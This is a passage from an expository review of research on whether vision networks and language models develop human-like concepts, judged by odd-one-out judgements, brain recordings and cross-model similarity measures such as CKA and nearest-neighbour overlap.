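The correct answer is the one that most people gave, so a network can score higher than a typical person. Before the extra training, the networks did well on boundary triplets but poorly on broad distinctions. One transformer trained as a classifier scored 36% on broad distinctions, barely better than guessing. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because the images shared textures, colours or backgrounds. Someone who saw only its results on boundary triplets would have concluded that its concepts were very human-like.

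Training on more general tasks gave mixed results. A captioning network of the kind that Tschannen and colleagues developed scored 70% on the boundary triplets, well below the best classifier. But the boundaries separate ImageNet categories, so networks trained on ImageNet labels had an advantage. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which can answer open questions about pictures, did about as well as the better vision networks at every level, or slightly better. They did much worse than networks trained to match people's judgements.

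Muttenthaler and colleagues began that extra training by fitting an image-text network to people's choices on THINGS. They used its representation to cluster ImageNet pictures and judge a very large number of new triplets, then trained other networks to reproduce those judgements. Afterwards, the classifier represented lizards as similar to other animals. The networks' uncertainty about broad triplets also correlated more strongly with how long people took to answer, at about 0.5 compared with less than 0.2 before.

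The networks also became much more like one another. A shared set of human judgements caused this convergence, whereas in Park's artificial world the cause was training on more tasks. The experiment shows that developers can give very different networks a more human-like arrangement, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

The extra training also helped the networks recognise a category from a single labelled picture, improving accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. People had chosen the categories in these tests, so a representation organised around human categories would be expected to help. The improvement therefore may not show that the human arrangement is a good one for any learner.

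### Learning new tasks from a few examples

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, tried to make networks more human-like without training them on human judgements. They proposed that human representations of objects are suited to learning new distinctions from a few examples, because people can't know in advance which features of an object will matter next. A painter might care that an apple is red and a hungry person that it can be eaten, and in an unfamiliar game it might have an arbitrary role. Training a network to learn new distinctions from a few examples is called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

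The experiment needed thousands of meaningful tasks, which came from the internal activity of CLIP. A second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, represented this activity with a large set of units, only 64 of which were active for any one picture. Many of these units matched recognisable concepts, such as fabric items, small animals or kitchen objects. Each unit defined one task, predicting whether and how strongly a picture activated it, which gave 7,251 training tasks.

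In each round of training, the learner saw 120 photographs in a row, usually about half of them positive examples of some task. It wasn't told what the task was, but it received the correct answer after each prediction. After a "yes" for a coat, a "no" for a teapot and a "yes" for a sofa, it might start to expect a "yes" for curtains.

Each photograph passed through one of four frozen image encoders. CLIP and SigLIP2 had learned from pictures with text, while DINOv3 and MAE had learned from pictures alone. A single linear step between the encoder and the learner could rescale and combine the encoder's units. After training, Demircan and colleagues compared only the output of this step with people's similarity judgements. A linear step can't add information about a picture, so any improvement in the match had to come from changing how the existing information was represented.

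They also trained a multi-task model on the same tasks and pictures, with a linear step of the same size. This model had a separate readout for each task, so it didn't need to infer which task it was doing. Comparing the two models shows what learning to learn adds beyond training on the same tasks.

To compare the representations with people, Demircan and colleagues turned the similarities in each triplet into probabilities. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the similarities of the three pairs, then the probability of choosing the first pair as the most alike is

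*P*₁ = exp(*s*₁/*T*) / ( exp(*s*₁/*T*) + exp(*s*₂/*T*) + exp(*s*₃/*T*) )

where *T*, fitted separately for each person, controls how strongly similarity determines the choice. With *T* = 1, the original toy network would leave out the cow with a probability of 44% and the deckchair with 36%. If the person chose the deckchair, this near miss would cost less than a confident error.

For all four encoders, the meta-learned representations predicted people's choices on THINGS better than the original ones did. They also did better at every level of the Levels dataset, except that CLIP showed no clear difference on triplets from a single category. Demircan and colleagues then used data from people who had learned hidden rules by trial and error, such as whether an object belongs in a kitchen. For all four encoders, a simple learner predicted these people's guesses better when it used the new representations.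 In a similar task with rewards, the predictions improved for DINOv3 and MAE but not for CLIP or SigLIP2.

Meta-learning also did better than the multi-task model in most comparisons. The multi-task model was competitive in the four exceptions, two on triplets from a single category and two in the task with rewards.

Toy network D suggests a possible reason. It represents both cows and beaches, but its beach unit is ten times as strong as its cow unit. A permanent readout for cows can learn over the whole of training to ignore the beach unit. A learner with five examples would probably be misled, because the beach unit dominates the similarities. To help such a learner, the linear step has to make every concept that might matter reasonably prominent, which also affects odd-one-out choices.

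This result suggests refining the hypothesis to distinguish training on many fixed tasks from training to handle new ones. The multi-task model amounts to thousands of narrow classifiers, because its list of tasks is fixed. The meta-learner has to handle tasks that are not on any list, which is closer to answering open questions. This requirement seems to have made its representations more human-like than training on the list alone did.

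Demircan and colleagues also repeated the training with tasks based on CLIP's raw activity, in which concepts are mixed together, and with tasks from an earlier layer, which mostly concern textures, patterns and parts of objects. Both usually gave less human-like results. The researchers conclude that tasks need to be high-level and sparse, meaning that each concept applies to only some of the pictures. But these two versions had only 768 and 499 training tasks, compared with 7,251 in the main experiment, so having fewer tasks could explain some of the difference.

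Demircan and colleagues also compared the representations with brain scans of three people who each looked at thousands of THINGS pictures over 12 sessions. Meta-learning improved predictions in all seven higher visual areas they tested, including areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. In these areas, it also did better than multi-task training for every encoder. Sparse, high-level tasks had no consistent advantage over other kinds this time, so learning to learn seems to have mattered more than which concepts the tasks involved. With only three people, it is hard to know how general these results are.

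The tasks are also influenced by human data. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its concepts are subject to the human-data confound. Training DINOv3 on tasks derived from those concepts could transfer human concepts to a network that was not trained on captions. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks depend on what CLIP can represent. The confound doesn't explain why meta-learning beat the multi-task model, which was trained on the same tasks, but it means the experiment can't show that a learner would develop human concepts without human data. Showing that would require tasks from another source, such as acting in a physical environment.

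### Triplets for language models

Language models can answer odd-one-out questions in words. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements on the THINGS objects from two models that are now very old. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), these were ChatGPT-3.5, which used only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also use pictures.

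Du and colleagues summarised each model's judgements by giving every object a position on 66 dimensions. They could interpret many of these, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Earlier work had also described human judgements with 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists them, including "metallic or artificial", "food-related", "valuable or precious" and "long or thin". Objects formed similar clusters for models and people, and the models' dimensions also matched activity in several areas of the visual cortex. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts and people's concepts as similar in fundamental ways but not identical.

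The models had read an enormous amount of human writing, so we would expect them to associate cows with other animals. Their differences from people may be more informative about what text leaves out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts derived from language models predicted people's choices on THINGS, but not as well as possible, and diverged from people on visual dimensions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words and found that models without experience of the world did not recover the features that depend on the senses and movement.

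In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) examined whether adding pictures to the training makes models' similarity judgements more human-like, using 77 models whose weights are public. For 128 of the THINGS objects, they asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two items was more like a third. They built a map of the objects from each model's answers, rotated and scaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

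Models trained with pictures were no closer to people than text-only models, and were slightly further away after the researchers accounted for other differences. The study included few models trained with pictures, however, so this is weak evidence that pictures make models less like people.

*Instruction tuning* was the strongest predictor of a good match with human judgements. In this stage of training, a model that has learned to continue text learns to carry out requests. These usually cover many kinds of task, so the result could support the hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations. The researchers measured the models' answers, not their internal activity, so a model without instruction tuning may represent a concept such as cows in the same way and simply be worse at answering the question. People also write many of the examples for instruction tuning or judge the model's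 answers, so the better match may come from the additional human data rather than the variety of tasks.

Other results count against a simple link between generality and human-likeness. GPT-5.4's similarity judgements were further from people's than those of some open models with much lower scores on general tests. The similarities from FastText, a set of word embeddings that can't answer questions, came notably close to people's judgements. Larger models matched people better on average, but after the researchers accounted for other differences, the number of units in each layer mattered more than overall size. Studdiford and colleagues caution that these results are all correlations between finished models, which differ in many ways at once.

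### Typical birds

People regard some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin is a typical bird, and a dress is a more typical item of clothing than a plaster. Psychologists collected ratings of this kind in classic experiments from the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used those ratings to test more than 40 language models on 1,049 items in 34 categories.

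They first grouped the items by how close together they were in each model's representation, then compared these groups with the human categories. The score they used is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. All the models did better than chance, averaging about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that learned to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are even older and simpler word embeddings, came close to modern models. So a model can recover broad human categories from text without being large or being trained on a general task.

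The match was much weaker within categories. For most models, an item's closeness to its category had a correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings of how typical the item is. A model might group robins and penguins with other birds without representing the robin as more typical.

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficient the groupings were. A grouping *C* of the items *X* gets the score

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* · *D*

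where *I* is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is, *D* is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group, and *β* sets the balance between the two. Lower scores are better. Dividing eight animals into two groups of four gives an *I* of 1 bit. Giving each animal its own group raises this to 3 bits but reduces *D* to zero. A good score therefore requires few groups with similar members.

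The models' groupings scored better than people's. Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories are less compact because they preserve details that are useful in varied situations. If so, pressure towards compact representations might make models less human-like, the opposite of what one might expect from a simplicity bias. But *D* depends on distances between a model's representations, which can't be obtained from people's ratings. Groupings formed from those same distances could score better than human categories for that reason alone.

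### Different concepts behind the same choices

Agreement with human similarity judgements rules out some ontologies. If a network sorted pictures mainly by whether they contained grass, its similarity judgements would often differ from people's, and fitting a linear transformation would not help unless the network also represented the objects. When a fitted network predicts people's choices about objects left out of the fitting, it must represent some distinctions that matter to people.

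But even perfect agreement with human judgements would not show what each unit represents. Suppose the first toy network instead had one unit for the sum of the animal and beach activity and another for the animal activity minus the beach activity. The cow's activity would be (3, 3), the seagull's (7, −1) and the deckchair's (1, −1). The three similarities would still be 0.60, 0.80 and 0, so every choice would stay the same, even though neither unit would represent animals or beaches.

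In studies like Du and colleagues', researchers choose between such descriptions by requiring every number to be positive or zero, and most to be zero. This makes the dimensions easier for people to name, but the requirement comes from the researchers. Finding a dimension for animals in a model's answers is therefore not enough to show that the model itself uses a separate concept of an animal.

The choice of objects also limits the test. Every item in THINGS has an English name and is easy for people to identify in a photograph. Using only such objects presupposes that the world divides into them, which is part of what a shared ontology would have to explain. The test can't detect a concept that applies to no single object, like the Polynesian sailors' reference island.

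## Comparisons with brain recordings

Unlike odd-one-out choices, brain recordings can show how people respond to a picture when nobody asks them to compare it with anything. They also measure many parts of the visual system separately, so they can reveal that a network might match people in how it encodes edges but not in how it encodes cows. Most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, a brain scan that measures changes in blood oxygen levels and gives one reading for each *voxel*, a block of tissue about two millimetres across.

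### Two ways to score a network

The fitted method predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's units. Let *X* be a table of the network's activity, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and let *Y* be a table of the brain responses, with a column for each voxel. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, choose the table of weights *W* that minimises

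‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder to fit noise, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to new pictures.

The other method, *representational similarity analysis*, involves no fitting. Researchers calculate how much the network's activity differs between each pair of pictures, and do the same for a region of the brain. The score is the correlation between the two sets of differences.

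The toy networks from the beginning show how much the two methods' results can differ. Suppose a brain region has one voxel that responds at +2 to photographs with a cow and −2 to those without, and another that responds at +1 to photographs with a beach and −1 to those without. The table gives the scores of three of the networks on the same four photographs, assuming no noise and measuring differences as squared distances.

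| Network | Cow voxel, fitted | Beach voxel, fitted | Similarity analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cow unit only) | Perfect | No better than guessing | 0.97 |
| C (cow and beach units) | Perfect | Perfect | 0.69 |
| D (beach unit ten times as strong) | Perfect | Perfect | −0.27 |

Fitting hides the difference between C and D, because a small weight cancels out the strong beach unit. Similarity analysis ranks D last, although D holds all the information. It ranks A first because this region responds mainly to cows, so a cow classifier can get a nearly perfect score without representing the beach.

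Because brain recordings are noisy, researchers estimate the highest score a perfect model could reach, called the *noise ceiling*. For example, *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025) compares each person's similarities with the average of seven other people's. A model that does as well as that average has reached the ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.4, a raw correlation of 0.2 is half of what is possible. Some researchers don't correct their fitted scores for the ceiling, because doing so can confuse data quality with effect size. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

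A good fitted score can also come from a feature that merely accompanies the one in the brain. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that researchers often test a fit on the same general kind of pictures they used to make it. If nearly all the cows in those pictures stand on grass, a network's grass units can predict the cow voxel. Unusual pictures have exposed gaps of this kind. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain responses. The networks fully captured the lower-level representation of real objects but not the higher-level one, and they captured neither for artificial objects.

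### Networks trained to describe scenes

Doerig and colleagues tested whether training a network to describe scenes gives it more brain-like representations than training it to list the objects in them. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions and reported whether they had seen each one before. The photographs came from COCO, a large collection in which each picture has five captions written by other people.

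The researchers first passed the captions alone through MPNet, a language model that turns a whole sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, and averaged the five embeddings for each photograph. Although MPNet had never received a picture, the similarities between its embeddings matched the similarities between brain responses in many of the higher visual areas. The researchers also fitted a map from brain activity to embeddings and used it to pick, from 3.1 million captions, a suitable description of what someone was looking at.

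Doerig and colleagues tested whether the captions matched the brain only because they name objects. They compared embeddings of whole captions with embeddings of just the object category names, just the nouns or just the verbs, and with averages of the embeddings of separate words. In the higher visual areas, whole captions matched the brain better than any of these. But shuffling a caption's words hardly changed its embedding (the correlation with the original was 0.91), and shuffled captions matched the brain about as well. MPNet may recover the original meaning of such simple sentences even when the words are shuffled. If it can't, the match shows that these brain areas reflect which things and activities occur together in a scene, but gives little evidence about whether they reflect who is doing what to whom.

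In the more important experiment for the hypothesis, ten networks learned to produce a photograph's caption embedding from its pixels, and ten others learned to list the object categories in it. Both groups had the same design, random starting points and 48,236 training photographs, none of which the people in the scanner had seen. In a similarity analysis, the caption-trained networks matched the brain better than the category-trained networks across a wide range of higher visual areas. The result was the same with another network design, ResNet-50.

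A linear readout could recover object categories about as well from the caption-trained networks as from the category-trained ones, but it recovered caption embeddings better from the caption-trained networks. This supports the information claim, since the networks trained on the richer target kept the information the narrower task needed and more. The caption-trained networks also matched the brain better than the caption embeddings themselves did, probably because they kept visual details that captions leave out, such as the positions of objects.

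Doerig and colleagues then compared the caption-trained networks with 13 others, all trained on more than a million pictures and some on hundreds of millions. The caption-trained networks matched brain activity significantly better than all 13 in two of the three large regions of higher visual cortex, and better than all but one in the third. They outperformed even a network trained to label pictures from ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, chose those categories for their relevance to people and found that this improved the match with higher visual areas.

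However, the human-data confound is especially strong here because the caption-trained networks' targets came from MPNet, a language model trained on a vast amount of text. MPNet's developers had also trained it to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same COCO picture, which emphasises what people agree on when they describe a picture. People in the scanner may also have silently described the photographs to remember them, which would make captions better predictors of their brain activity.

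The task was also not fully open, because a network that outputs a caption embedding produces one fixed summary of each picture and never has to answer a question about it. The experiment therefore supports only part of the hypothesis, that a target which depends on more of the scene leads to more brain-like representations. A related study, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), compared the two kinds of network again, this time using people's similarity judgements. It identified a group of high-level brain areas that seem to share an organisation with language, and the caption-trained networks closely approximated the structure of that group.

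### Better captions

Online workers wrote COCO's captions, which are only about 11 words long. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, replaced them with descriptions from five vision-language models and embedded every caption with five language models trained only on text. They then predicted how the same eight people's brains responded to 906 photographs, in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

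The human captions were the least predictive of the six sets. With one of the better language models, they gave an average correlation of 0.34 in the body areas, 0.29 in the face areas and 0.32 in the place areas. The best machine-written captions raised these to 0.37, 0.31 and 0.36. In each area the best captions averaged 28 words or more and mentioned more visual details. But one set of machine-written captions that were more fluent than the human ones, and no longer, also did slightly better than them, so detail may not be the only reason. The best caption embeddings predicted brain activity almost as well as the image networks did.

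Text embedders, which developers train further on tasks such as search, classification and judging whether two passages mean the same thing, did better than models that only predict words. They also came closer to people's judgements of how similar the pictures are. Training on more tasks could explain this. But embedders, unlike models that only predict the next word, also learn to summarise a whole passage in one list of numbers, which this test requires.

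### Whether captions help an image network

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, first made language look important for predicting brain responses. Wang, Kay and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating natural language into vision models improves prediction and understanding*, used CLIP to predict the Natural Scenes recordings. For the best-predicted voxel, it explained 78% of the variation in responses to new pictures. In the higher visual areas, CLIP also explained more unique variation, meaning variation the other models could not explain, than a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels or the language model BERT.

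But CLIP also learned from hundreds of times as many pictures as an ImageNet classifier does, and more varied ones. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, tried to isolate the captions by using SLIP, a family of networks from Meta. The comparison works as follows:

1. Take two networks of the same design, so that design can't explain any difference.
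2. Train both on the same pictures. One learns only from the pictures, while the other also learns to match them with captions.
3. Fit each network to the same brain recordings in the same way, and test both on new pictures.
4. If the network with captions does better, the captions are probably the reason. If it doesn't, CLIP's advantage over older classifiers must have another source, such as its larger and more varied collection of pictures.

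Conwell and colleagues compared networks with the same design and training pictures, and found no evidence that training with captions improved predictions of brain activity. They did find strong evidence that captions improved predictions of how people said pictures made them feel. Bavaresco and colleagues cite a finding that the pictures a network learns from matter more than its training objective.

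Different controls may partly explain the apparent conflict between this result and the advantage of caption training in Doerig and colleagues' experiment. Their control networks learned category labels, whereas the controls in a comparison like the SLIP one learn from the pictures themselves. Labels for a fixed set of objects may be an unusually poor training target, in which case captions could beat labels without adding anything to good training on pictures alone. The scoring may also contribute. Doerig and colleagues compared their networks with brain recordings without fitting a map between them, so a network could score higher just by making the right features more prominent. A fitted map can make the same change, as it did for toy network D.

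### Captions and monkeys

If caption embeddings predict human brain activity because language has shaped human vision, they should be much worse at predicting brain activity in an animal that has no language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested this using scans of four people and electrodes in the brains of six macaque monkeys, with 1,000 of the captioned photographs that both species had seen. It compared vision-only networks trained without labels, vision-language networks including CLIP and SLIP, and language models given only the captions. The table gives the average correlations between predicted and actual brain responses.

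| Brain area | Vision only | Vision and language | Language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, higher visual | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, higher visual | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human, early visual | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted activity in the higher visual areas of macaques about as well as in those of people. Macaques can't have learned these representations from words, so the fact that caption embeddings predict human brain activity is not evidence that language has reorganised human vision. Doerig and colleagues had suggested that caption embeddings might also predict activity in macaques, so the result doesn't conflict with their account. In both species, the vision-language networks did no better than networks trained on pictures alone.

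Conwell and colleagues also looked for anything distinctively human that language might explain. Of the variation they could explain in people's higher visual areas, 67% also appeared in the macaques and in at least one of the models. The vision model uniquely explained slightly more of the rest than the language model did (18% compared with 15%). But language models had a small advantage in some areas towards the front and sides, including one that responds to bodies and may represent how they are arranged in a scene.

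The overlap between macaque brain recordings and human descriptions is mild evidence for a natural ontology, because it suggests that people's words partly reflect divisions already present in what primates see. But people and macaques inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor, so they could divide up a scene in the same way for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine.

Researchers still disagree about whether language affects human vision. *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing networks with brains is too indirect to settle the question, because nobody knows exactly what drives a network's score. The paper adds evidence from people with brain damage and concludes that language does affect human visual perception. That could be true even if captions add nothing to an image network,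 since language can influence a person's vision in other ways.

### The same pictures with different tasks

Another way to test the effect of a task is to keep the network design and training pictures the same and change only the task. *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks* (Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) does this with 18 networks from Taskonomy, a collection of networks trained on indoor scenes. The 18 networks shared an encoder design, training pictures and a learning method, and each had learned one task. Some tasks concerned the flat image, such as finding edges or removing noise. Others concerned three-dimensional layout, such as which way a surface faces, or meaning, such as classifying the scene.

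The researchers compared the networks with the brain activity of 16 people looking at indoor scenes. Different tasks gave the best match in different places:

- Early visual areas were most like networks for flat-image tasks, especially edge detection.
- Areas along the upper, or dorsal, route through the visual system were most like networks for three-dimensional tasks.
- Areas along the lower, or ventral, route were most like networks for tasks that concern meaning.

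Many brain areas matched a mixture of tasks. For each of 15 areas, Dwivedi and colleagues combined the three networks that matched it best. In nine areas, the combination explained more than 60% of the variation that the noise ceiling allowed. The combinations explained much less of the total variation, with a median of 4% and a maximum of 27%, because most of the variation in these recordings was noise.

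No single narrow task in this set produced the best match everywhere, which fits the idea that the human visual system serves many purposes. But each network was trained on only one task, and the researchers combined the networks' scores afterwards. The study therefore doesn't show that one network trained on all the tasks would develop a more brain-like representation. The meta-learning experiment by Demircan and colleagues, which compared two kinds of training on thousands of tasks, comes closer to testing that.

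The match between tasks and areas also depends on how researchers measure it. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used the same family of networks as Dwivedi and colleagues but compared them with single cells in macaques. It also tested layers throughout each network, whereas Dwivedi and colleagues had used only the last two layers of the encoder. In V4, a middle stage of the visual system, tasks that concern meaning mostly gave the best match, whereas flat-image tasks had best matched the human scans there. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, networks trained on very different tasks matched about equally well when compared by their best layers. The same paper summarises an earlier study of human scans in which object and scene classification gave the best match in every area. Relying on only one of these results could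 therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which task makes a network most brain-like.

### Brain-like networks without labels or captions

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models with a high-level visual area in people and monkeys, and concluded that only deep networks trained with labels might explain it. The other models included hand-designed feature detectors, and networks that learn from pictures alone have improved a lot since then.

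Raugel and colleagues used one of these, DINOv3, which learns mainly by giving consistent representations to different views of the same picture. They trained versions that differed in size, amount of training or type of picture, all without labels or captions. They compared these networks with the Natural Scenes scans and with recordings from *magnetoencephalography*, which can track brain activity from moment to moment by detecting its magnetic fields.

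Training raised the largest network's average correlation across all analysed voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation for the best voxel reached 0.45. These scores are not corrected for noise. The correlation reached half of its final value after about 2% of the training. The match with early visual areas developed first, while the match with areas at the front of the brain took far more pictures to develop. The order of processing also became more brain-like, with early layers matching early brain responses and later layers matching later ones.

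Network size had a smaller effect. A network with 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.107 at the end of training, compared with 0.096 for one with 21 million. The benefit of size was greatest in high-level brain areas, so a whole-brain average partly hides it.

To test whether the type of picture matters, the researchers trained three networks of the same size on 10 million pictures each. One set contained ordinary photographs, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. All three networks became more brain-like during training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs had the highest scores, even in V1. The people in the scanner were also looking at ordinary photographs, which the other two networks had not been trained on, and this could partly explain those networks' lower scores.

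A single objective without labels, captions or questions can therefore produce representations that predict brain activity, so training on many different questions is not necessary for this. The vision-only networks in Conwell and colleagues' comparison with macaques were also trained without labels, and they scored as well as networks that had learned from captions. Human choices still affected Raugel and colleagues' photographs, because many came from public Instagram posts.

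The variety of pictures also matters when networks are trained with labels. According to *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, a ResNet-50 trained to classify a broad range of objects or places predicted responses in brain areas that specialise in faces, bodies or places better than one trained to classify only faces.

### A few shared dimensions

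Networks with such different objectives may get similar scores because the scores depend mostly on what the networks have in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in the activity of networks with different designs, tasks and training data. For each dimension, they measured how far other networks shared it and how well it matched human brain scans.

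The dimensions that most resembled the brain were those that many networks shared, whatever their task. Chen and Bonner could reduce a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. This supports a limited form of the convergence claim, since networks and people seem to represent natural images using some of the same dimensions. But networks trained on many different tasks developed these dimensions, so breadth of task can't be what produces them.

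It also limits how well brain scores can test the information claim. If fewer than ten dimensions account for most of a network's score, two networks could score almost the same even if only one of them represented the colour of the man's hat, the number of people on the beach and whether the boat could float. Training on more general questions might add that kind of detail to a network without raising its brain score.

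## Comparisons among existing general-purpose and specialised models

Chen and Bonner compared networks that other people had trained, as most studies of convergence do. Surveys like theirs can cover far more models, and far more capable ones, than an experiment like Park's. But the most capable models are usually also larger, newer and trained on more data, often from the same parts of the web. A survey can therefore show that more capable models are more alike, but not whether training on more varied tasks caused the similarity.

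### Seventy-eight vision networks

The best-known survey is by Huh and colleagues, who use it to support what they call the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as photographs and captions, are converging on the same statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, much as a photograph or a caption records only part of a scene.

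One study tested how well 78 vision networks with different designs, objectives and training data could be adapted to 19 visual tasks. It sorted the networks into five groups by how many tasks they solved, then measured how similar the networks within each group were. The networks that solved the most tasks closely resembled one another, while those that solved few varied more.

The networks were tested on the 19 tasks after their original training. A network trained on a single objective can do well on many of them, so the survey measures how many tasks a network can do, not how many it was trained on. The survey supports the idea that competent networks converge, but it is only indirect evidence about training on more general tasks.

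Huh and colleagues also cite experiments in *model stitching*, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. If the combined network still works, the later layers can use the early layers' representation. Stitching worked between a network trained to classify objects and one trained to classify places, especially at early layers. However, the trained connection can convert one format into another, for example by turning down the overactive beach unit of toy network D. Successful stitching is therefore better evidence that two networks hold the same information than that they arrange it the same way.

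### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues made a more surprising comparison, between vision networks and language models trained without pictures. They took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave each picture to a vision network and its caption to a language model, and checked whether the two models represented the same items as similar to each other.

Suppose one item is the photograph of the cow on the beach. The researchers find the ten pictures that the vision network represents as most similar to it, and the ten captions that the language model represents as most similar to its caption. If two of the ten items appear on both lists, the score for this photograph is 0.2. In general, the score for item *i* is

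*s*ᵢ = |*V*ᵢ ∩ *L*ᵢ| / *k*

where *V*ᵢ and *L*ᵢ are the two lists of neighbours and *k* is the length of each list. The overall score is the average across all items. It is 1 if every list matches, and about 0.01 if the two models have nothing in common, because each list contains ten of the 1,024 items.

Language models that predicted text better were more like the vision networks, and stronger vision networks were more like the language models. But even the strongest pairs in the main comparison scored only about 0.2, meaning they shared about two neighbours out of ten. This overlap is far above chance but far from a single shared representation.

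The trend also provides little evidence about task generality itself. All the language models learned to predict text, so the stronger ones differed from the weaker ones in size, data and skill but not in objective. The trend counts as evidence about general tasks only if predicting more varied text amounts to performing more tasks, as Huh and colleagues argue.

Comparing CLIP before and after further training comes closer to testing the hypothesis. CLIP was more similar to the language models than the other vision networks were, but this similarity decreased after it was trained further to classify ImageNet pictures. The hypothesis predicts this if training on a narrow task discards information that captions mention. But the further training also replaced captions with labels, so CLIP may instead have lost some of what it had learned from human language.

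### Similarity between unrelated networks

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons why a similarity score can be high even when two networks have nothing in common.

The first is width, the number of units in a layer. If a layer has thousands of units and the researchers use only about a thousand inputs, there are so many directions of variation that some in one network will line up with some in the other by accident. For two unrelated representations with *d* units each and *n* inputs, this contributes roughly

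*d* / (*d* + *n* − 1)

to CKA. With 2,048 units and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.67. With 100,000 inputs, it falls to 0.02.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, this gives 768 chances to find an accidental match. In an online demonstration that accompanies *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, two unrelated representations get a CKA of 0.825. Width accounts for 0.669 of that, and choosing the highest-scoring pair of layers accounts for the rest.

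Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if they were not converging. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layers. After many shuffles, they find the level *τ* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and make it the new zero:

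corrected score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)

Scores below *τ* count as zero. If the original score is 0.70 and *τ* is 0.60, the corrected score is only 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models get stronger, their representations become more similar in which items are near one another, but not in how far apart the items are. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

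The correction matters less for Park's city networks. Their layers had only 128 units and there were thousands of cities, so width should have added very little to their CKA scores.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a cow on a beach might be any other farm animal, because the collection contains nothing closer. Two models could therefore agree on the neighbour even if they measure similarity between scenes quite differently. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by searching for neighbours in much larger collections.

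With 1,024 items, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama scored 0.135 for overlap between their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they scored 0.008. When only the nearest neighbour counted, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the larger collection, both models may find reasonable matches that no longer overlap. For a brown cow standing side-on at the seaside, a vision network might choose other brown animals standing side-on, while a language model might choose other cows at the seaside, whatever the angle.

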